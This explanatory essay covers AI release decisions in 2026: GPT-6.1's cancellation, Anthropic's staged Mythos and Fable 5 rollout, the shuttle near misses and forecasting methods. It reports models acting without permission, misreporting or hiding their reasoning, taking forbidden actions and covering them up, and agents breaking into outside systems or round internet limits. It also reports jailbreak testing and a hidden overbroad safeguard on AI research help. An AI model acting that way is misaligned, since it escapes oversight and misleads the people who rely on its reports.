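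In this case the warnings came from the company's own researchers. GPT-6.1 wrote better than GPT-6, managed complex tasks alone and was less likely to give up when a job became difficult. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that it continued with tasks without asking for permission, used outside tools when doing so could be risky, and sometimes misled users about what it had done.

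Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the bar for staying within its authority and reporting its work. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes a statement in which she described a trade-off between respecting limits and continuing to try when a task is hard. Training a model to be more persistent may therefore make it more likely to overstep.

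The decision fits a promise OpenAI had made well before the scandal. In its May 2025 review of the sycophantic update, the company wrote that it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches, and said it would change that. Sixteen months later it blocked a launch partly because of deception, which is some evidence that it had learned from the earlier mistake.

OpenAI also lost less by cancelling GPT-6.1 than a company usually would by abandoning a model. It planned to keep the base model and train it further, so it did not have to write off most of its investment. Its customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, that model set off about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks. OpenAI had a somewhat similar fallback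 plan for GPT-4o in 2024 but did not use it.

OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny that month:

- **Incidents.** The company had admitted that its agents had got into Australian and US government websites and posted users' images online. It apologised to Australia the day after the cancellation, as The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports.
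- **Lawmakers and courts.** A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.
- **Its own statements.** OpenAI had called for the industry to slow down. It had also paused training of its most capable models the week before, after an agent found a way around its internet restrictions. The company said the cancellation was a separate matter.

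This makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI's judgement had improved or its incentives had changed. Suppose releasing a faulty model would earn the company 15 units more than holding it back, and the fault has a 1 per cent chance of causing an incident that would cost the company 1,000. The expected loss is 10, so the company releases the model. If hearings and lawsuits double the cost of an incident, the expected loss rises to 20 and the company cancels the release, although it is no better at judging risk than before. If instead the cost stays the same but the company learns from recent incidents that the true chance is 2 per cent, the expected loss also rises to 20, and an outsider would see the same cancellation.

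In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for more safety tests, which shows that it could hold back a model when governments were putting much less pressure on it. It was the second delay that summer, and a Chinese competitor, Moonshot AI, had released a strong open model the same day, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. But nobody can recall published weights, so OpenAI had a stronger reason to wait than it did with GPT-6.1, which it could have withdrawn.

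On 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. By then it had cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes these findings from the system card and argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow.

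Poor reporting was one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have relaxed its standards once commercial pressure returned, or the fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2. A direct comparison of GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1 would help show which, but the findings Mowshowitz quotes compare it with GPT-6. A similar result would be a better test of OpenAI's judgement if it came when a rival was about to launch and there was no hearing that week.

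### How far to trust these accounts

Employees are more likely to contact a journalist about a fight than about a meeting where everyone agreed, which makes conflict look more common than it is. Serious problems can also go unreported, because people who fear for their jobs may say nothing. The sources for Kahn and colleagues all asked for anonymity because they worried about breaking confidentiality agreements.

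The number of articles can make the evidence look stronger than it is. City AM, The Decoder, Windows Central and others wrote about OpenAI's shortened tests in April 2025, but they were summarising the same Financial Times story, so they add no evidence beyond its eight sources. The accounts of GPT-4o are somewhat more independent because Fortune confirmed parts of the story with its own sources, though some of the same people may have spoken to several newspapers.

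Former staff have their own views about how a company should develop AI. Kokotajlo was already a critic of OpenAI's safety work when he commented on the break-in. Jan Leike, who said after the GPT-4o launch that safety had lost out to "shiny products", went on to work for Anthropic, a competitor. They may still be right, and they may have left because of what they saw. People who speak for the company also have an obvious interest. In defending the release of o1, Kolter and Nakasone defended a process that their own committee oversaw. The New York Times disclosed in its article about the employees' emails that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

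Hindsight also affects which warnings people remember. OpenAI wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the signs before the Hugging Face break-in could have led to an earlier response. Staff on call in June did not know which alert would matter. Suppose employees send a serious warning before eight launches in ten, and one launch in ten goes badly whether or not anybody warned about it. A reporter who looks into the bad launches will find an ignored warning before 80 per cent of them, even though the warnings did not help predict which launches would go badly. Judging whether executives were wrong to dismiss the two employees would require knowing how many similar emails the executives received and how many of those were followed by no harm.

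Documents written before the outcome are more reliable than memories. The employees' emails and the invitations to the GPT-4o party were written before the break-in, so knowledge of it could not have influenced them. But somebody chose which documents to show a reporter, and an email in which an executive agreed to a delay would be much less likely to leak.

Similarly, the larger number of stories about OpenAI doesn't by itself show that it hurries more than its rivals, because it is the best-known AI company and has many former employees who talk to the press. At any company, a rushed week of tests that leads to no incident gives people little reason to call a journalist. Launches that a company quietly postpones are even harder to find. For example, Kahn and colleagues mention in a single sentence that Murati had earlier delayed releases at the request of safety teams, without saying which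 models or for how long.

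## Staged deployment and the lessons drawn from near misses

A developer that doubts its tests can compromise between launching and waiting by releasing the model in stages, first to its own staff, then to selected partners, then to everyone. The early stages provide information while few people are exposed to the model and the developer can still withdraw it.

### What an early stage can reveal

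Real use reveals problems that tests miss, partly because there is so much more of it. Suppose a serious fault appears in one conversation in a million. A team that runs 10,000 test conversations has a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, while partners who hold a million have a 63 per cent chance. If the developer skipped the partner stage and released the model to the public, and users held 100 million conversations, the fault would appear about 100 times.

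The testing rule from earlier gives a rough value for a stage. In that example, a model had a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw that would cause a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss from releasing it to everyone was 50. Suppose a limited release causes only a hundredth of that harm and has an even chance of revealing the flaw in time to fix it. The stage then reduces the expected loss by about 25, as much as another week of testing.

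The saving depends on who takes part. If the early users are security teams vetted by the developer, they have no reason to use the model for an attack, so they may have only a 5 per cent chance of discovering that criminals could get around its safeguards. For a flaw of that kind, the stage is worth about 2.5.

### How bias can enter

People who want to launch may treat a stage without incidents as proof of safety. In the example of the one-in-a-million fault, suppose the developer starts with a 5 per cent chance that the model has it. After 10,000 conversations without incident, the chance is still 4.95 per cent. After a million, it is about 1.9 per cent. A manager could tell the board that the stage "passed without incident" in either case, though the longer stage gives much stronger evidence of safety.

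Staged deployment also makes it easy to put off safeguards, which people with present bias tend to do. A team can postpone a monitoring system while only colleagues use the model, because the team trusts them, and again while only partners use it, because they have been vetted. Either choice may be sensible, but together they leave the work for the last weeks before the public launch, when the date is firm.

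By the final stage, the developer has spent money on the model and publicized it, which can lead to escalation of commitment. A manager may also be reluctant to halt a release late because customers who have built products on the model would suffer if it disappeared. This reluctance is not a bias, because the manager is considering future harm.

### Experiments on lucky outcomes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, by luck or by a narrow margin. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked NASA staff, contractors and students to assess the fictional manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager, short of time, had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design fault. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the fault appeared after launch, but the spacecraft happened to be at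 a helpful angle to the sun and still sent back its data. In the last version, the angle was unhelpful and the mission failed.

Participants rated a manager who made the same decisions in every case, with only luck separating the near miss from the failure. They rated the manager almost as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much higher than after the failure. A company that promotes people on the same basis will reward those who cut tests short and are lucky enough to avoid a failure.

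In a further experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Those who had learned that the rover had survived earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, although everyone received the same figure for the chance of damage. The near misses seem to have made that risk feel less dangerous.

Taking more risk after a near miss can be reasonable. When nobody knows the true chance of damage, safe trips through earlier storms are evidence that it is low. Dillon and Tinsley's participants already had a figure for that chance, so the safe trips should have mattered less to them. The rover was also imaginary, so they risked no real loss.

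How people understand a near miss affects what they do next. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that participants who saw a past hurricane as having done no harm were less inclined to take precautions. The effect disappeared or reversed when the description made clear how close the storm had come to causing harm.

Records from real companies show a similar split. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Their safety improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents without a clear warning of serious danger. An AI developer may likewise respond quickly when a tester breaks its safeguards in front of staff, but slowly to a monitoring gap that no model has yet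 exploited.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, the first in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttle came home safely each time, and the engineers and managers came to regard a certain amount as acceptable.

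Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticised this reasoning in an appendix to its report. On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not meant to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong. He compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot does not make the next one safe.

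A run of successes was also weak evidence for statistical reasons. Before the accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 67. At that rate, the first 24 flights had a 70 per cent chance of all returning safely. Feynman reported that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while some engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

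The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued that the weather was too cold for the O-rings. They could not prove it, partly because the discussion centred on flights with damage, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. After NASA objected, their managers overruled them. When the commission that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights, it found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. An AI developer that reviews only the deployment stages in which something went wrong could miss a pattern in the same way.

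The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of such damage the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The commission had put much of the blame on schedule pressure and poor communication. Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, with each decision looking reasonable beside the previous one, and had not knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. If Vaughan is right, the mistake was sincere, and it would have been hard to notice from inside NASA because the standard for acceptable damage shifted as evidence of damage accumulated.

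Seventeen years later, NASA lost Columbia and another seven people. A piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank during the launch in January 2003 and hit the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable images. Managers had come to treat the foam loss mainly as a maintenance problem that could delay the next flight.

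The previous October, a large piece of foam had come off the same part of the tank and struck a booster. Managers asked for an investigation but kept flying, and the due date for its results slipped past Columbia's launch. They were working towards a fixed date, 19 February 2004, when NASA planned to launch a module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. NASA held to the date partly because the station had run far over budget and the agency was trying to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep a promise. The board concluded that the schedule had influenced how managers dealt with the foam.

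### The trouble with reading accidents backwards

Hindsight affects the shuttle inquiries, as it does the accounts of ignored warnings at OpenAI. The shuttle had thousands of parts whose failure could destroy it, and most of the worries engineers raised never led to an accident. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that knowing how an event had turned out made people think it had been more predictable. Investigators who have watched film of the foam strike are subject to the same bias.

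NASA also flew 87 successful missions between the two accidents, many of them with foam loss, so a manager who predicted disaster after every strike would nearly always have been wrong. The loss rate depends on which flights one counts. The part of the tank that shed the foam that destroyed Columbia had lost foam on only seven known flights, including Columbia's last. One loss in seven is far more alarming than one in about a hundred, but in 2002 there had been only six such flights, and none had ended in the loss of a shuttle.

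The accident inquiries can't establish how often accepted damage leads to disaster, or that deadline pressure caused the loss of Columbia. They are better evidence of how people reasoned, because memos, meeting notes and emails from before each accident show managers justifying a decision to continue on the grounds that earlier damage had not led to disaster.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between stages, OpenAI and several universities studied possible misuse, such as automated propaganda, and the company said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But propagandists might have hidden their use of the model, and two graduate students had already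 published their own replica of the full version. OpenAI released the weights at each stage, so it could not undo any of the releases.

In 2026, Anthropic staged the release of a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release, although its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require that decision. It gave the model to organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 others, according to its *Project Glasswing* page.

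Two months later, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff get an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale with safeguards, and existing partners can move to Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards |
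| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both new models after a US government order |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces that the government has lifted the restrictions |

### What Anthropic learned between April and June

The partners' work showed that the model's hacking ability was real. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that checking and patching them had become the bottleneck. Because the partners were defenders, their work could provide little evidence about whether safeguards would stop an attacker.

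Anthropic had planned another stage for testing safeguards. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes its April announcement that it would first try new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk. A public trial on a weaker model is a sensible way to learn about safeguards because real attackers can take part. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic describes the model's safeguards as an extension of earlier work but does not explain what it learned from attacks on Opus.

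The evidence in that announcement comes mostly from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Fable 5 relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner tried single harmful requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test.

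A thousand hours is a lot of testing, but attackers can spend far more time after a launch. If a universal jailbreak took 5,000 hours to find on average, testers would have had only about an 18 per cent chance of finding it in 1,000. Five hundred attackers would put in 5,000 hours by working ten hours each. Anthropic seems to have understood this, since it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough for its monitoring to catch.

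The timing is harder to explain. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release. On 9 June, it called its new safeguards robust enough. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model then largely because it felt more confident in the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier.

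The company probably did not build and test the safeguards within that week, because it later said that testers had spent thousands of hours on them in the weeks before the launch. The post of 2 June may have been out of date when it appeared, or final results may have arrived during the week. Anthropic may instead have changed what it required. The post described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, but those it launched were strong and imprecise, blocking most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

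That was a reasonable way to hurry, because some of the burden fell on biologists, who were annoyed by it. The company may still have been too optimistic about how strong the safeguards were. Checking this would require the forecasts its staff made before the tests, such as how many hours they expected a jailbreak to take.

Fable 5 launched nine weeks after the partners first got access. In the model by Landolt and colleagues described earlier, the best head start for defenders at this step was 24 weeks, or 12 if there was only one security hole. The shorter head start is less worrying than this comparison suggests, because in the model, attackers get full use of the AI once the head start ends, while Fable 5's safeguards would still prevent that if they hold. But a shorter head start also makes defenders more dependent on those safeguards.

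### The first weeks after the launch

The last step was by far the largest. Anthropic went from about 200 organisations to a product that it described three days later as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Almost at once, users raised a new kind of complaint, about a safeguard that made Fable 5 less helpful with requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) recounts that, after an outcry, the company made the safeguard visible and said it had made the wrong trade-off. Staff could have spotted the problem earlier, since the policy was in the system card, but wide release brought in people with a strong reason to object.

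The next day, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. To comply, the company had to switch off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials appeared to have learned of a jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known security flaws that other public models could also find. It objected that if every company had to recall models over such narrow findings, all new releases would essentially stop.

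Anthropic and the government interpreted the same event in the two ways that Tinsley and colleagues studied. The company saw a narrow jailbreak that did no harm as evidence that its layers of protection were working, while a worried official might have seen it as a sign that somebody had got partway through them within three days. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed no special ability, but still trained a better classifier to block it before restoring the model. Bove (2026) reports that the government worked with the company on Fable 5 in the intervening time.

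Part of Anthropic's defence resembles the pattern Vaughan described. Anthropic argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. That comparison helps judge how much danger one more release adds. But if every developer compares its next model with earlier ones, and a year without disaster makes those look safe, the accepted level of risk can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. An absolute limit would prevent this, though nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to apply one precisely.

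The recall also shows that a developer can undo a release quickly, at least when it keeps the weights to itself. It is less clear that a company with that many users would do so without a government order. Officials also pressed for a more cautious first stage for GPT-5.6, asking OpenAI to limit it to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

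### Robinson's case against releasing and repairing

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, watching for problems and strengthening safeguards in response. In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from the company and attacked this approach in an essay for The Atlantic. According to The Indian Express, Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its framework for catastrophic risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches.

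Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", whose scale grows as models become more capable. Fixing problems only after they occur is tolerable when a chatbot gives bad advice, but much less so when a model can break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

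Whether expected harm rises depends on how fast the company learns. Suppose each generation of models doubles the damage that a failure can do, while lessons from past failures cut the chance of one by 30 per cent. Expected harm then grows by 40 per cent per generation. It would fall only if the lessons cut the chance of failure by more than half each generation. Robinson's claim therefore depends on how fast the potential damage grows and how fast the chance of failure falls, and outsiders don't have good data on either rate.

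He also blamed over-optimism. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's safety approach starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He thought the moment called for humility, which does not come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. This fits the research on overconfident executives, and Robinson saw more launches from inside than almost any other public critic, but it is still one person's judgement of his colleagues. The published quotations include no forecast that turned out wrong, and competition could also explain the company's sprint "from one launch to the next", as he put it.

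Robinson wanted developers to borrow from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, which use several independent protections so that no single failure causes a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* adds that those industries learned much of this from accidents that killed thousands of people. Their history supports his case for redundancy, but it also involved trial and error. He also called for new science to ensure, before anyone builds significantly more capable models, that they would behave safely when nobody is watching.

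OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra supports this defence, because it found the model's faults before release. OpenAI has also long argued more generally for iterative deployment, on the grounds that nobody can predict in a laboratory everything people will do with a model, so some lessons come only from use. Robinson's argument doesn't refute this, but it implies that a developer should learn those lessons while its models are still too weak for mistakes to do much harm.

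### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to drop the final stage. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to control, and some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

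Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem. Others wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. A compromise would be to sell products for business, science or mathematics that draw on a model without giving customers access to its full abilities. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Inc. Russia noted that outsiders can't check how dangerous the models are, because the sources are anonymous and the models are secret.

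Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and removes the pressure of a public launch date. But a model can do harm while its developer is testing or using it. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. It said, for example, that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

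Events earlier in the year support Anthropic's point. OpenAI said the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use. After that incident and similar ones at Anthropic, both companies paused some tests to add monitoring, according to PBS. A developer that treats staff use as the safe first stage may delay the safeguards that stage needs.

Developers can also be tempted to rush internal use. A model that speeds up research is useful from the first day, so delaying staff access sets the developer back immediately, much as delaying a launch does. Internal use may also get less scrutiny, because a company usually publishes its test results at public release, which is also when millions of strangers start looking for faults.

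A company can add a check before this stage, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It was worried enough about the model to spend 24 hours reviewing its behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. The review went well, but the company later found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and trusting its monitoring of the model's reasoning too much. It also saw rare cases in which its models took clearly forbidden actions, and a few in which they seemed to cover them up. Anthropic published these findings as warning signs and said it was not confident that it had found every problem of this kind.

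## Tests of methods for correcting judgement

A developer that keeps underestimating its testing time, or suspects that its staff are talking themselves into a launch, can change how its staff forecast and make decisions. Researchers have tested several inexpensive ways to do this. Forecasts tend to improve when planners start from the record of similar projects or when employees bet on outcomes. Training and genuine disagreement have improved decisions in experiments. Premortems make people less confident, but there is much less evidence that they improve plans. Nearly all of these results come from students, public works and ordinary companies, so applying them to an AI release takes some guesswork.

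### Forecasting from past projects

In reference class forecasting, a planner sets aside the details of the new project and collects similar finished projects. The planner works out how far each one overran, decides where the new project belongs in that range, and adds enough time or money to give the desired chance of success.

Suppose a developer plans four weeks of tests for a new model, and its last eight test programmes overran their plans by 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 120 per cent. The median overrun is 35 per cent, so the developer needs about 5.4 weeks for an even chance of finishing on time. To cover seven of the eight cases, it needs 7.2 weeks, which allows for an 80 per cent overrun.

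Eight cases is a small sample. Even if the ninth programme resembles the others, it has a one in nine chance of overrunning by more than any of them, and 7.2 weeks will be enough about 78 per cent of the time, not 88. The choice of cases also affects the estimate. A manager who dismissed the two worst programmes as flukes would conclude that five weeks had an even chance of being enough and that 6.4 weeks covered every case.

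Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. The Treasury's guidance gives a range of additions, called uplifts, for each type of project. Planners start at the top of the range and reduce the uplift as they deal with known risks. For standard buildings, the top of the range adds 4 per cent to construction time and 24 per cent to cost. For equipment and development projects, which include new software, it adds 54 per cent to the time and 200 per cent to the cost. With a 54 per cent uplift, a test plan of four weeks would be extended to about 6.2 weeks.

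Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined whether overruns fell after the change. Beforehand, 50 large British public projects had cost an average of 38 per cent more than planned. The average overrun for 39 transport projects approved afterwards was 5 per cent. About 62 per cent of these stayed within budget, although the budgets were supposed to give them a 50 per cent chance of doing so. Park also looked at 68 American transport projects from the same period, whose planners had used computer simulations of risk instead. Only 53 per cent of these stayed within budget, although their budgets were supposed to give them a 70 per cent chance.

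The method probably helped, but the drop from 38 to 5 per cent is weak evidence of how much. The earlier group contained many kinds of project, while 35 of the 39 later ones were roads. Park left out cancelled projects and counted only cost increases after the design was complete, although much cost growth happens earlier. A bigger budget also makes an overrun less likely without making the project any cheaper. A better forecast should have this effect, but people tend to spend spare money once they have it, and a testing team given 7.2 weeks may use them all on a job that needed five.

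*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found that later research is mixed but mostly favourable. In one comparison, the method outperformed others only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. A long study of a Danish public project costing billions of kroner found no improvement, because people with an interest in the estimate were still influencing it. The increases the method calls for can also be too large for anyone to accept. British rail planners would have to add 40 per cent to a cost estimate for an even chance of staying within the new figure, and 68 per cent to cut the chance of an overrun to one in ten.

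Flyvbjerg and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who originated the method with Amos Tversky, disagreed about whether it works against deliberate misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg, who promoted the method, thought it had little potential where politics was the main cause of bad forecasts. Kahneman told Park that it should still help if an independent agency did the checking, because the correction doesn't depend on why the forecast was wrong. But sponsors who know that an uplift is coming can lower their first estimate to offset it. At an AI developer, it would therefore be safer if someone outside the launch team kept the record of overruns and chose the cases.

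### Whether a new model has a fair reference class

One objection to relying on past test programmes is that every frontier model is new. Its abilities may differ from those of earlier models, and so may the tests and the tools for running them. A programme from a year ago, when staff did more of the work by hand, may be a poor guide to the next one.

This problem is manageable for schedules because a developer can build up a record quickly. Anthropic, for example, released four Opus models in less than six months of 2026. The developer must still choose between a narrow class, such as biology tests on its largest models, and a broad one, such as all its tests. Cantarelli and colleagues describe the same trade-off in construction, where narrower classes are more relevant but soon contain too few projects to be reliable. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, for example, so researchers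 estimating the cost of one have suggested using other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Flyvbjerg argues that the method helps most with projects an organisation has never attempted, because optimism is greatest there. He also considers the belief that "our project is different" a bias.

The risk of rare disasters is much harder to estimate from past releases, because even 20 safe releases are weak evidence that the risk is low. A developer could count more common problems, such as jailbreaks within a month of launch or safeguards that need emergency repair.

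People also have to use the record when they make a forecast. *Backward planning* describes an experiment by Buehler and colleagues in which students made unbiased predictions when researchers prompted them to apply their past completion times to the task at hand. The puzzle groups described earlier knew how long other groups had taken but were still too optimistic. A developer could avoid this problem by using past completion times as the default forecast and asking staff to justify any departure from it.

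Even with a perfect forecast, a developer may not allow enough time for testing. If it learns that its tests will take 7.2 weeks when it has only four, it may postpone the release or drop tests until the rest fit.

### Premortems

A premortem is an exercise in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and lists the reasons. In the version the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, the leader announces that the project has been a disaster, and everyone writes down possible causes alone. People then take turns reading out their reasons, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Writing alone lets people mention things they would normally keep quiet about. In one of Klein's examples, a research team had already spent 90 minutes planning a project when somebody pointed out during the premortem that the team would not have time to prepare its business case for an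 upcoming corporate review.

In an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Nobody checked whether the reasons were any good. Collins's *The premortem* points out that this finding is more modest than Klein's version of it, which was that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. If the exercise leads a safety team to list 13 dangers instead of ten, the extra three may be real or far-fetched.

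Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, tested the premortem by asking 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were too confident to begin with, and the study could not show whether they were, because the plan was never tested in an outbreak.

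The best evidence for premortems comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016). They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, working in teams, 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. A panel of senior academics scored the answers. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and they suggested better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to spot the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project the exercise was based on. There were at most 25 teams, each of four to six people, and the panel judged plans that nobody carried out.

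*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved word puzzles. Premortems reduced confidence, but people who did one mostly blamed their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely than those who didn't to do anything to improve their results. Participants worked alone, so a team whose manager has to revise the plan might do better.

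For a release, the best time for a premortem is probably before the developer chooses its tests, when a plausible cause of failure can still lead to a new test. A premortem in the last week before release might only worry people who have no time left to act on it. The leader could also insist on causes within the company's control, such as "we never tested the safeguards in other languages" rather than "a determined attacker got through".

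### Breaking a task into parts

Planners often forget steps, so listing them all should make a forecast more realistic. Kruger and Evans (2004) called this "unpacking" and found that it reduced the planning fallacy in everyday tasks, such as getting ready for a date. The team in the earlier example allows ten days because its tests take ten days to run. A full list might add two days for setting up, two for repairing the software and three for repeating odd results, for a total of 17 days.

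Other researchers have had less success. *Backward planning* cites two studies from 1997 in which similar methods didn't help. Unpacking seems to work less well when a task has few parts, has easy parts or is far in the future. Sometimes a detailed plan even makes people more optimistic, perhaps because it helps them imagine everything going well. *Unpacking Planning Fallacy* (Huang, 2021) found no benefit among online workers who unpacked a to-do list. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance rather than from gaps in people's knowledge.

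Planners who list every step will still underestimate the total time if they enter only the usual time for each one, as in the earlier example of five test stages.

In four experiments on a related method, people who planned backwards from the finish predicted later completion times than people who planned forwards. In the one experiment that followed participants until they had finished, the backward planners' predictions were also less biased. This may be because working backwards interrupts people's usual habit of imagining that everything will go smoothly. A test team could use either method to find missing steps, then apply its usual overrun to the total, but only if that overrun came from plans made the same way. If the old plans left out repairs and the new one includes them, applying the overrun would count the repairs twice.

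### Training people to notice bias

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested short training sessions that used either a video or a computer game that gave players practice and personal feedback. The games reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and at least 24 per cent two months later. The videos reduced it by at least 19 per cent both times. The study measured bias with tests, so it didn't show whether people would also make better decisions when nobody had mentioned bias.

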